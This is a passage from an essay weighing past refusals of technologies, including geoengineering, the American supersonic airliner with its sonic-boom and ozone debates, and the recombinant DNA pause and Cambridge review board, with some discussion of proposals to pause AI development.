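AI Impacts' *Resisted Technological Temptations Project* uses a narrower definition. It collects cases in which somebody could have expected to gain a lot from a technology but held back because of harms that would mostly fall on others. AI Impacts researcher Jeffrey Heninger has investigated three. One is nuclear power, where the project estimates the loss in some countries at billions of dollars a year. Another is geoengineering, which here means cooling the planet by spreading particles in the upper atmosphere to reflect sunlight. The third is the human challenge trial, in which researchers deliberately infect volunteers to test a vaccine quickly.

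AI Impacts' *Incentivized technologies not pursued* estimates that geoengineering could be worth $1 trillion to $10 trillion a year by mid-century, and that forgoing challenge trials for covid vaccines caused a one-time loss of a similar sum and 100,000 to a million lives. AI Impacts' *What stops valuable technologies from being pursued?* more vaguely puts the loss from forgoing the trials at many thousands of lives and billions or trillions of dollars. All these figures are order-of-magnitude guesses.

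The geoengineering case also shows that a small group can be enough to sustain a refusal. Climate scientists treated geoengineering research as taboo until the editor of a major climate journal broke with this in 2006, and within two years the number of papers had grown more than twentyfold. Advocacy groups have still stopped small experiments. With challenge trials, a public backlash against early experiments helped create ethical standards that review boards now apply without further public pressure. The picture that moved the public can therefore still have effects long after most people have forgotten it.

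AI Impacts says its biggest doubt is about who could have collected the money. If a cooler planet benefits everyone a little, perhaps no government was ever strongly tempted to pay for it. These cases are also hard to generalize from, because the researchers looked for valuable technologies that somebody passed up, so their sample leans toward refusals that look mistaken. A search for averted disasters would produce a different sample. Neither AI Impacts nor Maas tried to estimate what share of refusals were wise.

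The cases weaken the common objection that a lasting ban on AI would require a global police state because research would otherwise move to countries with fewer rules. AI Impacts' *Muddling Along Is More Likely Than Dystopia* replies that long-standing government restrictions on other technologies have not required such a state. The record is still growing, and Molnar (2026), in *The World Is Already Resisting AI*, describes a public list of current refusals of AI.

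### Resistance as a late signal

In Europe, refusals mostly came well after a technology was first used, which suggests that vivid pictures didn't directly cause them. Bauer estimates the time from first practical use to public controversy at about 20 years for nuclear power, 12 to 15 years for information technology and 8 to 10 years for biotechnology. Press coverage peaked in 1979 for nuclear power and 1989 for biotechnology in German newspapers, and in 1984 for computers in Italian ones. Governments noticed much sooner. The OECD, a group of mostly rich countries, published its first report on nuclear energy in 1956, when the first nuclear power stations had only just opened.

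Bauer reads the shrinking lag as a sign that the public was becoming more sensitive to technology. That's possible, but the trend covers only three technologies. Another explanation, also in his chapter, is that the fight over nuclear power prepared people for the later ones. By the time biotechnology arrived, Europe already had environmental groups, sympathetic journalists and a Green party in Germany, so opponents could respond faster than if they had needed to build new organizations.

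Europeans had pictured atomic disaster for decades before they fought over reactors, so the picture alone wasn't enough to make them resist. By the time they did, 20 years of reactor operation had produced some evidence. Someone who refused a reactor in 1976 should therefore be judged by what people knew in 1976, even if that person's image of disaster came from a 1930s film.

Bauer also compares resistance to acute pain, calling it "a signal that something is going wrong". Pain makes a person stop, pay attention to the sore place, rethink what they were doing and usually change it. He thinks resistance does the same for the people and institutions that introduce a technology. His example is a software project in a Swiss bank, where he traced how users' resistance affected the design over eight years. Elsewhere in Bauer's book, Roderick Martin describes how the printing unions of London's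 Fleet Street kept out computerized typesetting in the late 1970s, and how new owners brought it in about ten years later.

The comparison is useful because pain is a sign that something needs attention, but it doesn't show what the remedy is. A headache can come from a bad night's sleep or a tumor, and a sore foot seldom needs amputation. A government that meets resistance might change the design, move the site or let people have a say, all of which are less drastic than giving up the technology. Bauer thinks people often object to how officials and companies behave, including their lies, their secrecy and the unequal sharing of risks that Juma also stressed.

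Bauer's theory can't sort wise refusals from mistaken ones. He deliberately starts by assuming that resistance has a useful function and leaves its harmful effects for later, so almost any protest counts as a sign of something wrong, if only that somebody felt ignored. Resistance can also mislead, as pain does when people feel it in a limb they have lost, or when some cancers cause none until very late. Bauer accepts that resistance can do damage, for instance when a country holds so many hearings that nobody can decide anything.

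### Judging by the evidence of the time

Whether a refusal was wise or mistaken depends on the evidence available at the time, not on what happened afterward. People often judge decisions by their results, though. In *Outcome bias in decision evaluation*, Baron and Hershey (1988) gave participants descriptions of medical decisions and gambles that other people had made, together with the results. Participants thought better of a decision when it had turned out well, even though they understood that they had all the relevant information the decision maker had. The first of these experiments had only 20 participants, but *Outcomes Affect Evaluations of Decision Quality* (2023) repeated it with 692 people online and found the same pattern.

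An invented example shows how much the two ways of judging can differ. Suppose a pause costs $8 billion and removes a 10 percent chance of a $100 billion loss. There are four possible results.

| | The technology is harmful (10%) | The technology is harmless (90%) | Average cost |
|---|---|---|---|
| Society pauses | Pays 8 and avoids the loss | Pays 8 for a false alarm | 8 |
| Society goes ahead | Loses 100 | Loses nothing | 10 |

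Suppose a pause costs $8 billion and prevents a harm that has a one-in-ten chance of causing $100 billion in losses. The pause is worth making, because the expected loss it avoids is $10 billion. Yet in nine cases out of ten the harm would never have come, and critics could say afterward that the money was wasted. A society that paused in ten such cases would spend $80 billion and could expect to avoid about $100 billion in losses, with roughly nine false alarms and one success. A high share of false alarms among past refusals, including Hansen and Tickner's regulatory false positives, is therefore weak evidence that the refusals were mistaken.

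If the chance of harm is instead 5 percent, the average loss from going ahead is 5 and the loss from pausing is still 8, so the pause is mistaken. It will still prevent a disaster one time in twenty, and its supporters will then seem to have been right.

The break-even point in this example is 8 percent, the cost of the pause divided by the size of the loss. A vivid, frightening picture can make a 5 percent chance feel like 10 percent, so that a mistaken pause seems wise. A hopeful picture has the opposite effect by exaggerating the cost of the pause. If promoters convince everyone that a year's delay costs 12, people will go ahead at a 10 percent risk that they should have avoided. Nobody knows these probabilities to within a few points, so many real refusals will be too close to the break-even point to judge confidently.

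The example also assumes that a loss of 100 is exactly ten times as bad as a loss of 10. If it's worse than that, as losing a city is worse than the same number of scattered deaths, a country could reasonably give up 8 to remove a 5 percent chance of losing 100, provided the catastrophe is really possible.

"Available" evidence is hard to define. Bauer notes that the nuclear industry inherited a habit of secrecy from the military. If officials hide their safety studies, a public that refuses out of distrust may be deciding sensibly on the evidence it has, while a minister who has read the files, and could have published them, can see that the refusal is a mistake. It's fairer then to judge the public and the decision separately.

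### What else belongs in the sum

People who refuse a technology use something else, which has its own dangers. Suppose that in the invented example, people rely during the pause on an older technology with a 3 percent chance of causing the same loss of 100. The pause now removes 10 percentage points of risk and adds 3, so it reduces the expected loss by 7 but costs 8, and is no longer worthwhile. In the vaccine case, the alternative to a quick trial with infected volunteers was a slower trial during an epidemic. Both put people in danger, but the volunteers would have been identifiable and would have consented, while nobody can identify the patients who died because a vaccine came a month late.

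AI Impacts observes that regulators get blamed when they approve something that goes badly, get little credit when it goes well, and rarely answer for failing to approve something good. Officials with these incentives will refuse too often, even if they judge every risk correctly. Companies have the opposite bias. In *Regulating Transformative Technologies*, Acemoglu and Lensman (2024) model firms that don't bear all the damage they cause and so adopt technology inefficiently. A fair assessment of a refusal has to count the losses to everyone, including foreigners and people too scattered to complain. A refusal can be justified on that basis and still be unjust to the group that bears the losses. That injustice is a reason to compensate the group, but only sometimes a reason to change the decision.

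It also matters whether people can undo a refusal. A government that pauses and turns out to be wrong can lift the pause, and the loss may be only the delay. But when builders stop building, they also stop getting better at it. AI Impacts argues that this happened to nuclear power, whose costs had been falling in the usual way as companies gained experience, until construction slowed. A country that changes its mind 30 years later has to start with expensive designs and few people who have built a nuclear plant.

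Accepting a technology can be just as hard to undo as refusing it. *The Closing Window* (2026) is about governments that might want to restrain AI later and find that they can't. To keep that option open, major governments would have to remain able to impose sufficient restrictions if they came to think further development unacceptably risky. The paper considers a plan to put all large groups of AI chips in monitored data centers and track the production of new ones. Like a fire escape, such a system costs money now and may never be needed. A choice that is much easier to reverse than the alternative deserves some preference, and how much depends on how likely people are to change their minds.

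A refusal can also be right by luck. A town might block a chemical plant because people fear it will explode, and inspectors might later find that it could never have exploded but that its waste would have poisoned the wells. The town is better off without the plant. If anyone could have known about the waste at the time, the refusal was even wise, in the sense that the evidence justified it. But the townspeople pictured the wrong harm, so their success is no reason to trust their next prediction. Vivid foresight deserves credit for a good refusal only if the harm people pictured is reasonably close to the harm the refusal prevented.

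Most publics fear several things at once, and after the event their defenders will remember the fear that came true. The best protection against this is to check which fear most people gave, before the decision, as their reason for refusing.

### What a pause can teach

Besides removing a danger, a pause may teach researchers something. Take the 5 percent case, where a pause costing 8 removes an expected loss of only 5. Suppose that the next generation of the technology will bring its own 10 percent chance of losing 100, and that what researchers learn during the pause would halve that chance. The learning is worth another 5, so the pause now saves 10 at a cost of 8 and is worth making, which it would not be if the researchers learned nothing.

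*Risk Ceilings and Development Deadlines* (2026) calculates the net value of one more month of pause in AI development as *mA* − *w*, where *m* is the rate at which waiting produces useful knowledge, *A* is the hazard still ahead, and *w* is the extra danger during that month. A pause is therefore most valuable early, when most of the danger is still to come, and each month adds less than the one before. In one worked case, a 12-month pause does as much good as 7.48 months would at the starting rate, and it lowers the chance of catastrophe from 75 to 40 percent. These figures depend entirely on the inputs, above all on *m*, which nobody has measured well.

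Waiting doesn't always produce knowledge, though. Gans (2024), in *How Learning About Harms Impacts the Optimal Rate of Artificial Intelligence Adoption*, points out that the usual case for delay depends on researchers being able to discover the harms in something like a laboratory. If harms only show up when people use a technology, people learn nothing about them by pausing, and faster adoption may be the best way to learn.

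A second invented example, similar to his model, shows how much this matters. A technology brings a benefit of 1 a year for two years, but there's a 30 percent chance that it also does damage of 4 a year. On average it loses 0.2 a year, so a society that can't learn more about the risk should refuse it. Here is what happens if one year is enough to learn whether the technology does the damage.

| Choice | Expected result over two years |
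|---|---|
| Refuse for good | 0 |
| Adopt now, and stop after a year if it proves harmful | +0.5 |
| Adopt now, with no way to stop | −0.4 |
| Wait a year while laboratory tests settle the question, then adopt if it's safe | +0.7 |

Adopting the technology and stopping if it proves harmful loses 0.2 on average in the first year, but has a 70 percent chance of gaining 1 in the second. Waiting for a laboratory result does better because it avoids the first-year loss. If no laboratory test can settle the question, waiting gains nothing, and the choice is between trying the technology and refusing it for good. Trying it is a good idea only if people can stop. The fear that "we'll never be able to take it back" is therefore often more relevant than a fear about how bad the harm would be, even though it is harder to portray vividly.

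AI Impacts describes a trap of this kind in geoengineering. Opponents of experiments say nobody has shown the method to be safe, but that is partly because they have stopped experiments, including small ones. A moratorium that forbids research that could justify lifting it is a ban in practice, and people should judge it by the harms and lost benefits of a ban.

Some economists look for a middle way. Guerreiro, Rebelo and Teles (2026), in *Regulating Artificial Intelligence*, propose that a regulator either release a new system at once or test it on a limited scale first, then use the results to decide whether to release or withdraw it. Koh and Sanguanmoo (2026), in *Technology Speed Limits*, consider both learning by doing and learning by waiting. They assume that a firm cares less than society does about the harms or more about the gains, and that nobody can undo the technology's growth.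 Under these assumptions, a regulator best protects against the worst case by capping how fast the firm may scale up and adjusting the cap as information comes in. A firm does no harm by going slower than the cap, since it can still stop if bad news arrives. Koh and Sanguanmoo do not say where the cap should be or who should decide.

In March 2023 an open letter called on AI laboratories to pause the training of systems more powerful than GPT-4, then OpenAI's newest model, for at least six months. Koh and Sanguanmoo write that with hindsight the call seems premature, because more powerful systems haven't caused significant harm and building them has taught people a great deal. The first reason judges the call by its outcome, and harm would probably have been absent even if the risk had been 10 percent and the pause worth making. The second reason is stronger, because a critic in 2023 could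 have predicted that people would learn more from building the systems than from waiting. A supporter of the letter could answer that a six-month pause would have delayed those lessons only briefly, and that the laboratories were meant to spend the time writing shared safety rules.

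## The supersonic airliner

An aircraft makes a sonic boom for as long as it flies faster than sound, not just at the moment it "breaks the sound barrier", as many people think. A supersonic airliner would therefore bother people all along its route, whereas ordinary jets mostly bother those who live near airports.

An aircraft pushes on the air in front of it, and the push travels ahead at the speed of sound. When the aircraft flies faster than that, the pressure piles up into shock waves, thin fronts where the pressure jumps almost instantly. The FAA's *Enabling Supersonic Overland Flight* (2026) describes how shock waves from different parts of the aircraft merge on the way down into two, one from the nose and one from the tail, which people hear as a crack or a clap of thunder. The shock waves trail behind the aircraft in a cone, like the wake of a boat. The sine of the angle between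 the side of the cone and the flight path is 1 divided by the Mach number (the aircraft's speed as a multiple of the speed of sound), so at Mach 2 the angle is 30 degrees. The edge of the cone sweeps over the ground at the aircraft's speed, and everyone it passes hears one boom.

Engineers measure a boom by its overpressure, the amount by which it briefly raises the air pressure. The planners of the American airliner expected about 1.5 pounds per square foot (psf) when the plane was at cruising height. That is less than a thousandth of normal air pressure, which is about 2,100 psf, and no more than the change from riding an elevator up three floors. But the boom raises the pressure within a few thousandths of a second, which is why it rattles windows and makes people jump.

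### Oklahoma City, 1964

More than two years before the American government chose a design for the airliner, it let Oklahoma City residents hear what the plane would sound like. From February to July 1964, military jets flew over the city eight times a day, in the morning and early afternoon, and made 1,253 sonic booms. The National Opinion Research Center at the University of Chicago interviewed almost 3,000 adults who lived within 16 miles of the flight track, then interviewed them twice more. The interviewers described the survey as a general one about life in the area, but most residents brought up the booms before anyone asked. *Community Reactions to Sonic Booms in the Oklahoma City Area* (Borsky, 1965) reports these results.

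| | After 11 weeks | After 19 weeks | After 26 weeks |
|---|---|---|---|
| Typical boom under the flight track since the last interview (psf) | 1.13 | 1.23 | 1.60 |
| Seriously annoyed | 37% | 44% | 56% |
| Felt like complaining | 16% | 23% | 22% |
| Could learn to live with eight booms a day | over 90% | 81% | 73% |

Almost everyone said the booms made their house rattle or shake. About 40 percent of the people closest to the track said the booms startled or frightened them, and 10 to 15 percent said they interfered with sleep, rest or conversation. Yet fewer than 5 percent of residents called the FAA's complaint office during the six months, about one in twelve of those who were annoyed. Seventy percent didn't know where to complain, and only 14 percent thought they had a good chance of getting anything done. The number of calls therefore greatly understated how many people were annoyed.

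Supporters of the airliner could cite the finding that, after half a year of booms, nearly three quarters of the city felt able to live with them, which Borsky called an "overwhelming majority". Opponents could cite the quarter who didn't, the more than half who were seriously annoyed, and the fact that every figure had worsened since the spring.

The Air Force printed Borsky's report with a commentary by John Dunning, who chaired the National Academy of Sciences' committee on sonic booms, and Gordon Bain, who ran the airliner program at the FAA. They asked how large a majority would have to accept the booms before the government could call them acceptable to the public, but didn't offer a figure.

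Dunning and Bain also doubted one of the main findings, Borsky's view that people became more annoyed mostly because the booms got stronger. For part of July the pilots deliberately made weaker booms, but people's reactions didn't change, which is consistent with people simply getting tired of the booms. By then, some residents had also begun to organize against the tests, and the Air Force had brought in a fighter with an especially sharp boom. The test results aren't enough to separate these causes. I would put most weight on the final interviews in any case, because 1.60 psf was close to what the airliner was supposed to produce.

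People who liked the idea of the airliner minded the booms much less. Borsky compared two groups of residents. The friendly group thought that the airliner was essential to the country, that booms over their city were necessary and that booms did no damage. The hostile group believed none of this. At the end of the test, 25 percent of the friendly group were annoyed by the booms and 92 percent said they could accept them. In the hostile group, 76 percent were annoyed and 57 percent said they could accept them. Perhaps people's opinions shaped what they felt, or perhaps those who suffered most came to think badly of the plane.

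Some of the public's beliefs were wrong. More than 40 percent of residents thought the booms had damaged their homes, and they filed 4,530 damage claims. Engineers monitoring rented test houses found no visible damage, except that paint cracked faster at corners and over nailheads in two of them. Borsky found that 86 percent of the people who complained believed their homes were damaged, so the mistaken belief probably added to the protests.

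Unlike most publics in this history, the people of Oklahoma City could compare what they had imagined with what they heard. The test was imperfect because it had no booms at night, everyone knew it would end, and the small jets may have sounded harsher than a large airliner. The city also depended on aviation, and nearly a third of residents had personal or family ties to the industry, although Borsky found that these people reacted much like their neighbors. Even so, six months of booms are much better evidence than a film, and acceptance was highest at the beginning, when people had heard the least.

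### The opposition and the vote

The historian Suisman, in *The Great Boomdoggle*, divides the American opposition into three phases. Until about 1966 it depended largely on one man, Bo Lundberg, a Swedish aeronautical engineer. Then William Shurcliff, a Harvard physicist, took the lead with his Citizens League Against the Sonic Boom. In 1970 and 1971 the Coalition Against the SST ("supersonic transport"), a group of organizations, directed the final campaign in public and in Congress. On March 24, 1971, the Senate voted 51 to 46 against further funding, a few days after the House did the same. The government had already spent hundreds of millions of dollars on the project.

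Lundberg and Shurcliff, who opposed the plane, knew the physics well, so this wasn't a case of laypeople overruling experts. By 1970 many economists also opposed it, including Milton Friedman and Paul Samuelson, who disagreed on most other issues. President Nixon, Boeing and the labor unions supported it.

Suisman argues that the boom was the key to the opponents' victory, but the FAA had already proposed in April 1970 to ban civil supersonic flight over the country. By the time the senators voted, they had good reason to expect that the airliner would fly at supersonic speed only over oceans. They were mainly deciding whether taxpayers should go on paying for it, though they had also heard warnings about airport noise and damage to the atmosphere. Fear of the boom probably helped to kill the plane mostly by ruining its business case, since an airliner that couldn't use its speed between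 New York and Los Angeles would sell far fewer copies.

The ban took effect in 1973. The FAA explains that researchers at the time couldn't identify a level of boom that people would accept, and that nobody had good enough technology to monitor and control booms. It therefore banned supersonic speed, which is easy to check. It said it aimed to protect people from booms, and that quiet supersonic flight might one day be possible.

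### Was the noise as bad as people expected?

The objection about noise held up best. Concorde began flying to the United States in 1976, and people on the American coast soon reported booms from flights still out at sea. The FAA responded in 1978 by also prohibiting flights to and from American airports from causing booms that reached the coast. Engineers later traced the sounds to booms that the upper atmosphere had bent or reflected back down.

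A rough calculation shows how little time supersonic flights over land would have saved for each person exposed to the boom. People hear a sonic boom across a strip of ground about a mile wide for every 1,000 feet of the plane's altitude, so the strip under an airliner at 50,000 feet is about 50 miles wide. Between New York and Los Angeles, it covers some 120,000 square miles. At the average population density of the mainland United States in 1970, about 8 million people would have lived there. If 300 passengers each saved three hours, the total would be 900 hours, or about 0.4 seconds for each person who heard the boom.

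The flight was therefore worth making only if people on the ground would give up less than half a second of their time, on average, to avoid a boom. If the passengers' time was worth ten times as much as everyone else's, the threshold rises to four seconds. Routes over less populated land would have helped, and many people in Oklahoma City weren't seriously annoyed. But the conclusion holds even if the numbers change a lot.

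### Was it a waste of money?

No one knows how the American plane would have sold, but Britain and France went ahead with theirs. In 1962 they expected Concorde's development to cost about £150 million to £170 million. By the mid-1970s the cost had passed £1 billion. High inflation accounted for less than half of the increase.

Airlines had taken options on more than 70 Concordes, but the manufacturers built only 20. Six were for testing and development, and the other 14 went to British Airways and Air France. British Airways later made an operating profit on its Concordes, but it had acquired them very cheaply, and the British and French governments had written off the development cost. After an Air France Concorde crashed near Paris in 2000 and killed 113 people, passenger numbers never fully recovered, and both airlines retired the plane in 2003. The Soviet Union's rival, the Tu-144, carried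 passengers for only about seven months.

A defender of the American program could argue, with some justification, that the refusal itself contributed to Concorde's failure. The American ban closed the most valuable overland market in the world, which left Concorde with fewer routes and airlines with less reason to buy it. Pan Am and TWA, whose orders mattered most, dropped their options in January 1973, almost three years after the FAA proposed the ban and two months before it finalized it. They also objected that Concorde carried only about 100 passengers, used far more fuel per passenger than a jumbo jet, and could barely cross the Atlantic. Oil prices rose sharply only later that year, which made these problems worse.

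The defender could also say that the American design was larger and faster than Concorde, so it might have cost less per seat. But Boeing would have had to build much of it from titanium, which made it harder and riskier to develop than Concorde. The strongest economic argument for refusing, already available in 1971, was that airlines and banks should have been willing to pay for more of the plane if it was going to make money, but they left most of the funding to the government.

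People who refused the airliner also had a good replacement. Boeing's 747, which entered service in 1970, took longer to cross the ocean but made long flights affordable for many more people. Refusing the supersonic plane did eliminate jobs in Seattle, where Boeing was already laying off tens of thousands of workers. That loss was a reason to help the workers, but a weak reason to build a plane that few airlines would pay for.

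### The ozone warning

The ozone warning is harder to judge. Ozone is a form of oxygen that collects in the stratosphere, the layer of air in which these planes would cruise, and it absorbs most of the sun's harmful ultraviolet light. Jet engines produce nitrogen oxides, which destroy ozone in two steps:

NO + O₃ → NO₂ + O₂

NO₂ + O → NO + O₂

The second step regenerates the nitric oxide (NO) used in the first, so a single molecule can destroy ozone repeatedly. In August 1971 Harold Johnston, a chemist at the University of California, Berkeley, calculated in *Science* that a fleet of 500 supersonic airliners could cut the ozone layer roughly in half.

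By then the Senate had already voted. Shortly before the vote another scientist, James McDonald, had told Congress that water vapor from the engines would damage the ozone and cause more skin cancer, and supporters of the plane had mocked him because he also took reports of flying saucers seriously. Few voters had any picture of an ozone layer. The ozone warning came from experts, and most of it came too late to explain the refusal.

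The Department of Transportation spent about three years assessing the danger and published its findings at the start of 1975. It found that the few Concordes and Tu-144s then planned would have almost no effect, but that several hundred larger planes with existing engines could destroy about a tenth of the ozone. Newspapers picked up the reassuring finding, and some reported that Johnston had been wrong. He had overestimated the loss, but the department agreed with him that a large fleet would be dangerous without cleaner engines.

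Estimates of the ozone loss kept changing. In the late 1970s chemists remeasured an important reaction and found it much faster than they had thought, and models then predicted almost no loss, or even a small gain. After further corrections in the 1980s, the models predicted a loss again. In 2022 Sebastian Eastham and colleagues at MIT modeled a large fleet flying at Mach 1.6 and found that it would reduce the world's ozone by about 0.05 percent. A smaller fleet flying at Mach 2.2, several kilometers higher and with dirtier engines, would destroy about 17 times as much, which is still under 1 percent.

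So the mechanism was real, but the first estimate of its effect was far too high. The planes that Congress refused would have flown higher still, at about Mach 2.7, with engines not designed to limit nitrogen oxides. Given what people knew in late 1971, a modest chance of losing a large part of the ozone layer would have been a good reason to pause even a profitable airliner. But the ozone risk isn't evidence that the public foresaw the problem, since people had been worrying about noise and money.

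The dispute also had the unexpected benefit of bringing money and chemists into the study of the stratosphere. Mario Molina and Sherwood Rowland drew on that work in 1974 when they warned that chlorine from chemicals in spray cans and refrigerators was destroying ozone. They were right, and governments eventually phased out the chemicals.

### The proposal to lift the ban

The FAA's June 2026 proposal to replace the ban would allow civil aircraft to fly faster than sound over the United States if their booms raised the pressure on the ground by no more than 0.11 psf and the operator first showed that they could stay within this limit. The booms in Oklahoma City were 10 to 15 times as strong.

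Operators could meet the limit with a technique called Mach cutoff. Sound travels faster in warm air, and air near the ground is usually warmer than at cruising height, so a boom coming down at a slant bends away from the ground. If the plane is only slightly faster than sound, the boom turns back up before reaching the ground, and people below hear at most a low rumble that NASA compared to background street noise. In still air, this works up to about Mach 1.15. A typical airliner flies at about Mach 0.85, so the technique might save a little over an hour between New York and Los Angeles. The company Boom Supersonic demonstrated the technique in February 2025 with a small test aircraft.

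The other approach is to shape the aircraft so that its shock waves don't merge, which should soften the boom. NASA built the X-59 to test this. It first flew faster than sound on June 5, 2026 (Hatfield, 2026, *NASA's X-59 Aircraft Flies Supersonic for First Time*), and by late October it had made 41 flights and reached Mach 1.53 (Ryan, 2026, *NASA Takes Ownership of X-59 Supersonic Aircraft*). NASA still has to measure its sound on the ground. The FAA's proposal would still bar such planes if their booms exceeded 0.11 psf, however soft they sounded.

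On June 30 the government announced in the FAA's *Trump's Transportation Secretary Sean P. Duffy Announces Supersonic Flight Is Coming* (2026) that new aircraft could fly "without a sonic boom". That is a fair description of Mach cutoff, but a plane flying over Kansas at Mach 2, about Concorde's speed, would still break the proposed rule because its boom would reach the ground. The FAA proposes to drop the ban on speed but still protect people on the ground from booms, which suggests that the public's objection to the noise was reasonable.

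The rule was less well designed than the refusal behind it. Because the FAA banned a speed rather than a level of noise, even a quiet supersonic plane could not have flown ordinary routes, so companies had less reason to invent one. The FAA allowed exceptions for test flights but has issued only four permits, the first in 2003. By 2016 NASA had published measurements of successful Mach cutoff flights, and a decade later the ban is still in force. Requiring a review of the rule every ten years, say, would have taken little effort and might have caught the problem.

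The loss from the delay is unclear. The FAA estimates that its proposal would save about $2.4 million in paperwork over five years, but it has no data to estimate the value of faster travel or new business. Maharishi reports that American, United and Japan Airlines have ordered planes from Boom, which plans to fit them with only business-class seats. Saving some business travelers an hour has value, but the loss looks small compared with the booms that the ban prevented. No company had a quiet airliner ready to sell, either. This judgment would change if the ban had discouraged companies from developing one decades earlier, but there's no good way to check.

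The FAA has also decided that its proposal needs no environmental assessment, because it expects no environmental effects. This seems reasonable for a few planes flying slightly above the speed of sound. It's harder to defend as a precedent for large fleets flying at higher altitudes, because the estimates of ozone loss depended heavily on fleet size and altitude. Before writing the proposal, the FAA held eight listening sessions with manufacturers and trade associations. The public can comment on the proposal, and a further rule on takeoff and landing noise is due by the end of 2026, according to Walsh (2026), in *FAA Proposes New Rules For Civil Supersonic Flight*.

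NASA plans to fly the X-59 over several American communities and ask residents what they think of the sound. If they don't mind it, manufacturers will want a limit higher than 0.11 psf, so that planes can fly over land at Mach 1.5 or more. Regulators would then have to decide how large a majority is enough, a question Dunning and Bain left open in 1965.

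## Recombinant DNA

Nobody could experience the dangers of gene splicing before judging it, because they would come from microbes that nobody had made yet. The people of Oklahoma City, by contrast, could hear sonic booms before they made up their minds about the supersonic airliner.

Biologists cut DNA with enzymes that recognize short sequences of its four chemical letters, A, T, G and C. One, EcoRI, cuts the two strands at different places wherever GAATTC occurs, which leaves four unpaired letters, AATT, at each end. Because A pairs with T, any two of these ends will stick together, even if one comes from a toad and the other from a bacterium. Another enzyme seals the join. Biologists usually splice the foreign piece into a plasmid, a small ring of DNA that bacteria carry besides their main chromosome and sometimes pass to each other. They mix the plasmids with bacteria, and a few of the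 bacteria take one in. A bacterium that divides every 20 minutes has about a billion descendants after ten hours, and nearly all of them carry the foreign gene.

Biologists used *E. coli*, a bacterium that normally lives in the human gut. Berg, Baltimore, Boyer and colleagues (1974) warned in *Potential Biohazards of Recombinant DNA Molecules* that it can exchange genes with other bacteria, including some that cause disease. For an accident to become an epidemic, a laboratory worker would have to swallow some of the altered bacteria, which would then have to survive in the worker's gut or pass their plasmid to bacteria already living there. The foreign gene, perhaps one from a tumor virus or one for a toxin, would have to do harm there, and the bacteria would have to spread to other people. In 1974 nobody had good estimates of how likely these steps were.

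### The scientists' pause

The alarm began with an experiment that never happened. In 1971 Berg's group at Stanford planned to put DNA from SV40, a monkey virus that causes tumors in hamsters, into *E. coli*. Berg's student Janet Mertz described the plan at a summer course, and the cancer researcher Robert Pollack telephoned Berg to object. Berg's group joined the DNA in a test tube but never put it into bacteria. Yi (2025), in *Asilomar, Gene Cloning's Origins, and Its Commercial Fate*, traces a first safety meeting at Asilomar, in January 1973, to Mertz's plan. (Millions of people had already received SV40 by accident, in contaminated polio vaccine, and early follow-up studies had found no rise in cancer. That was reassuring about the virus, but it didn't show what the virus's genes would do inside a gut bacterium.)

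Later in 1973 another Stanford student, John Morrow, worked with Stanley Cohen and Herbert Boyer to splice toad genes into *E. coli*. Their method was easy enough for many laboratories to copy, and biologists at a conference that summer asked the National Academy of Sciences to look into the hazards.

Berg's committee asked for a narrower pause than people often remember. In its letter of July 1974, it asked scientists to put off experiments that would give bacteria new resistance to antibiotics or the ability to make new toxins, and experiments that would link DNA from animal viruses to plasmids. It asked them only to think carefully before splicing in ordinary animal genes. The committee admitted that its concern rested on "potential rather than demonstrated risk" and that some worthwhile research might never happen. No law backed the request, but everyone complied, according to the National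 Library of Medicine's *Recombinant DNA Technologies and Researchers' Responsibilities, 1973-1980*.

The pause lasted seven months. In February 1975 some 155 people met at Asilomar. Leber's history of the controversy, *Eine Kontroverse auf Tape* (2025), counts 16 journalists, three lawyers and one medical ethicist among them. Most of the rest were molecular biologists. After three days they agreed to resume work with precautions matched to the estimated risk. The National Institutes of Health (NIH), which funded much American biology, turned this scheme into guidelines in June 1976.

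The guidelines relied on two kinds of barrier. Physical containment ranged from P1, an ordinary laboratory, to P4, a sealed facility of the kind used for deadly viruses. Biological containment meant using bacteria that were unlikely to survive outside the laboratory. At the level called EK2, no more than one bacterium in 100 million was supposed to preserve the foreign DNA in conditions like those outside the laboratory. Roy Curtiss of the University of Alabama bred a strain that needed nutrients missing from the gut and died on contact with bile.

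### Cambridge takes it up

The public had no part in this until Harvard needed a building permit. It wanted to turn some rooms into a P3 laboratory, the second-highest containment level, and announced a public meeting in a local paper's classified advertisements without mentioning recombinant DNA. Few people came. Then on June 8, 1976, the Boston Phoenix ran a cover story called "Biohazards at Harvard", and a secretary showed it to the mayor of Cambridge, Alfred Vellucci.

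Vellucci had been fighting Harvard for years and had once proposed paving Harvard Yard for parking. He called a hearing for June 23, which happened to be the day the NIH released its guidelines. High school students sang "This Land Is Your Land" at the hearing. MIT's *Hypothetical Risk* records that Vellucci told the scientists to "refrain from using the alphabet" because most people in the room didn't understand their abbreviations.

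The public pictured the danger much more vividly than the scientists' letter had, but less precisely. Time's *Doomsday* quotes Vellucci as saying, "Something could crawl out of the laboratory, such as a Frankenstein." Later that summer he compared the hazard to the mysterious illness that had just struck a convention of Legionnaires in Philadelphia. The Harvard Crimson's *Testing 'God's Law'* reports that a residents' committee wrote to the local paper that an accident could be worse than a nuclear explosion, because death might be slow.

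But some of the questions were good. In *Asilomar Goes Underground*, Scheffler (2025) describes how Vellucci asked why anyone would do this work in one of the most densely populated cities in the country, and what went down the drains. Science for the People, a left-wing group of scientists, pointed out that the laboratory's exhaust would blow toward a daycare center. When Vellucci asked the dean of Harvard's public health school how he would feel if the laboratory were in his own town, the dean said he would sympathize. A gut bacterium could plausibly have escaped through the sewer, and this was much more likely than a monster.

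On July 7 the council voted 5 to 4 for a three-month "good faith" moratorium on P3 and P4 experiments, according to Science for the People's *Current Opinion*. The council later extended the moratorium by three months and then by 30 days.

### The review board

The council also asked the city manager, James Sullivan, to set up a review board. In a letter to the council, Sullivan (1976) explained why he had rejected two designs. He expected a panel of supporters, opponents and neutral citizens to split into camps that tried to win over the neutral members. He expected the same trouble from a panel of biologists, since biologists were already quarreling and most of them already had an opinion. He instead chose nine Cambridge residents from different walks of life, including a nun who worked for a local hospital, a former mayor who ran a business, a structural engineer, a public health nurse,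 a social scientist and an infectious disease doctor. None of the nine had experience in biological research, according to Cambridge Day, a local news site.

The board met twice a week for four months and ran itself much like a jury. It heard about 75 hours of testimony from at least 35 people and deliberated for another 25 hours. It required the research to be safe for the city "beyond all reasonable doubt". No laboratory could have met this standard if it were taken literally, but the members didn't take it as literally as Vellucci, who had told The Harvard Crimson he wanted "a 100 per cent guarantee". They also refused to consider whether universities might lose grants or researchers if the city banned the work. Their only comment on ethics was that the philosophical issues were beyond their task.

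They concluded unanimously that P3 research could go ahead under the NIH guidelines with a few additions, most of which the council adopted in the City of Cambridge's *Ordinance for the Use of Recombinant DNA Molecule Technology* (1977). These were the main ones:

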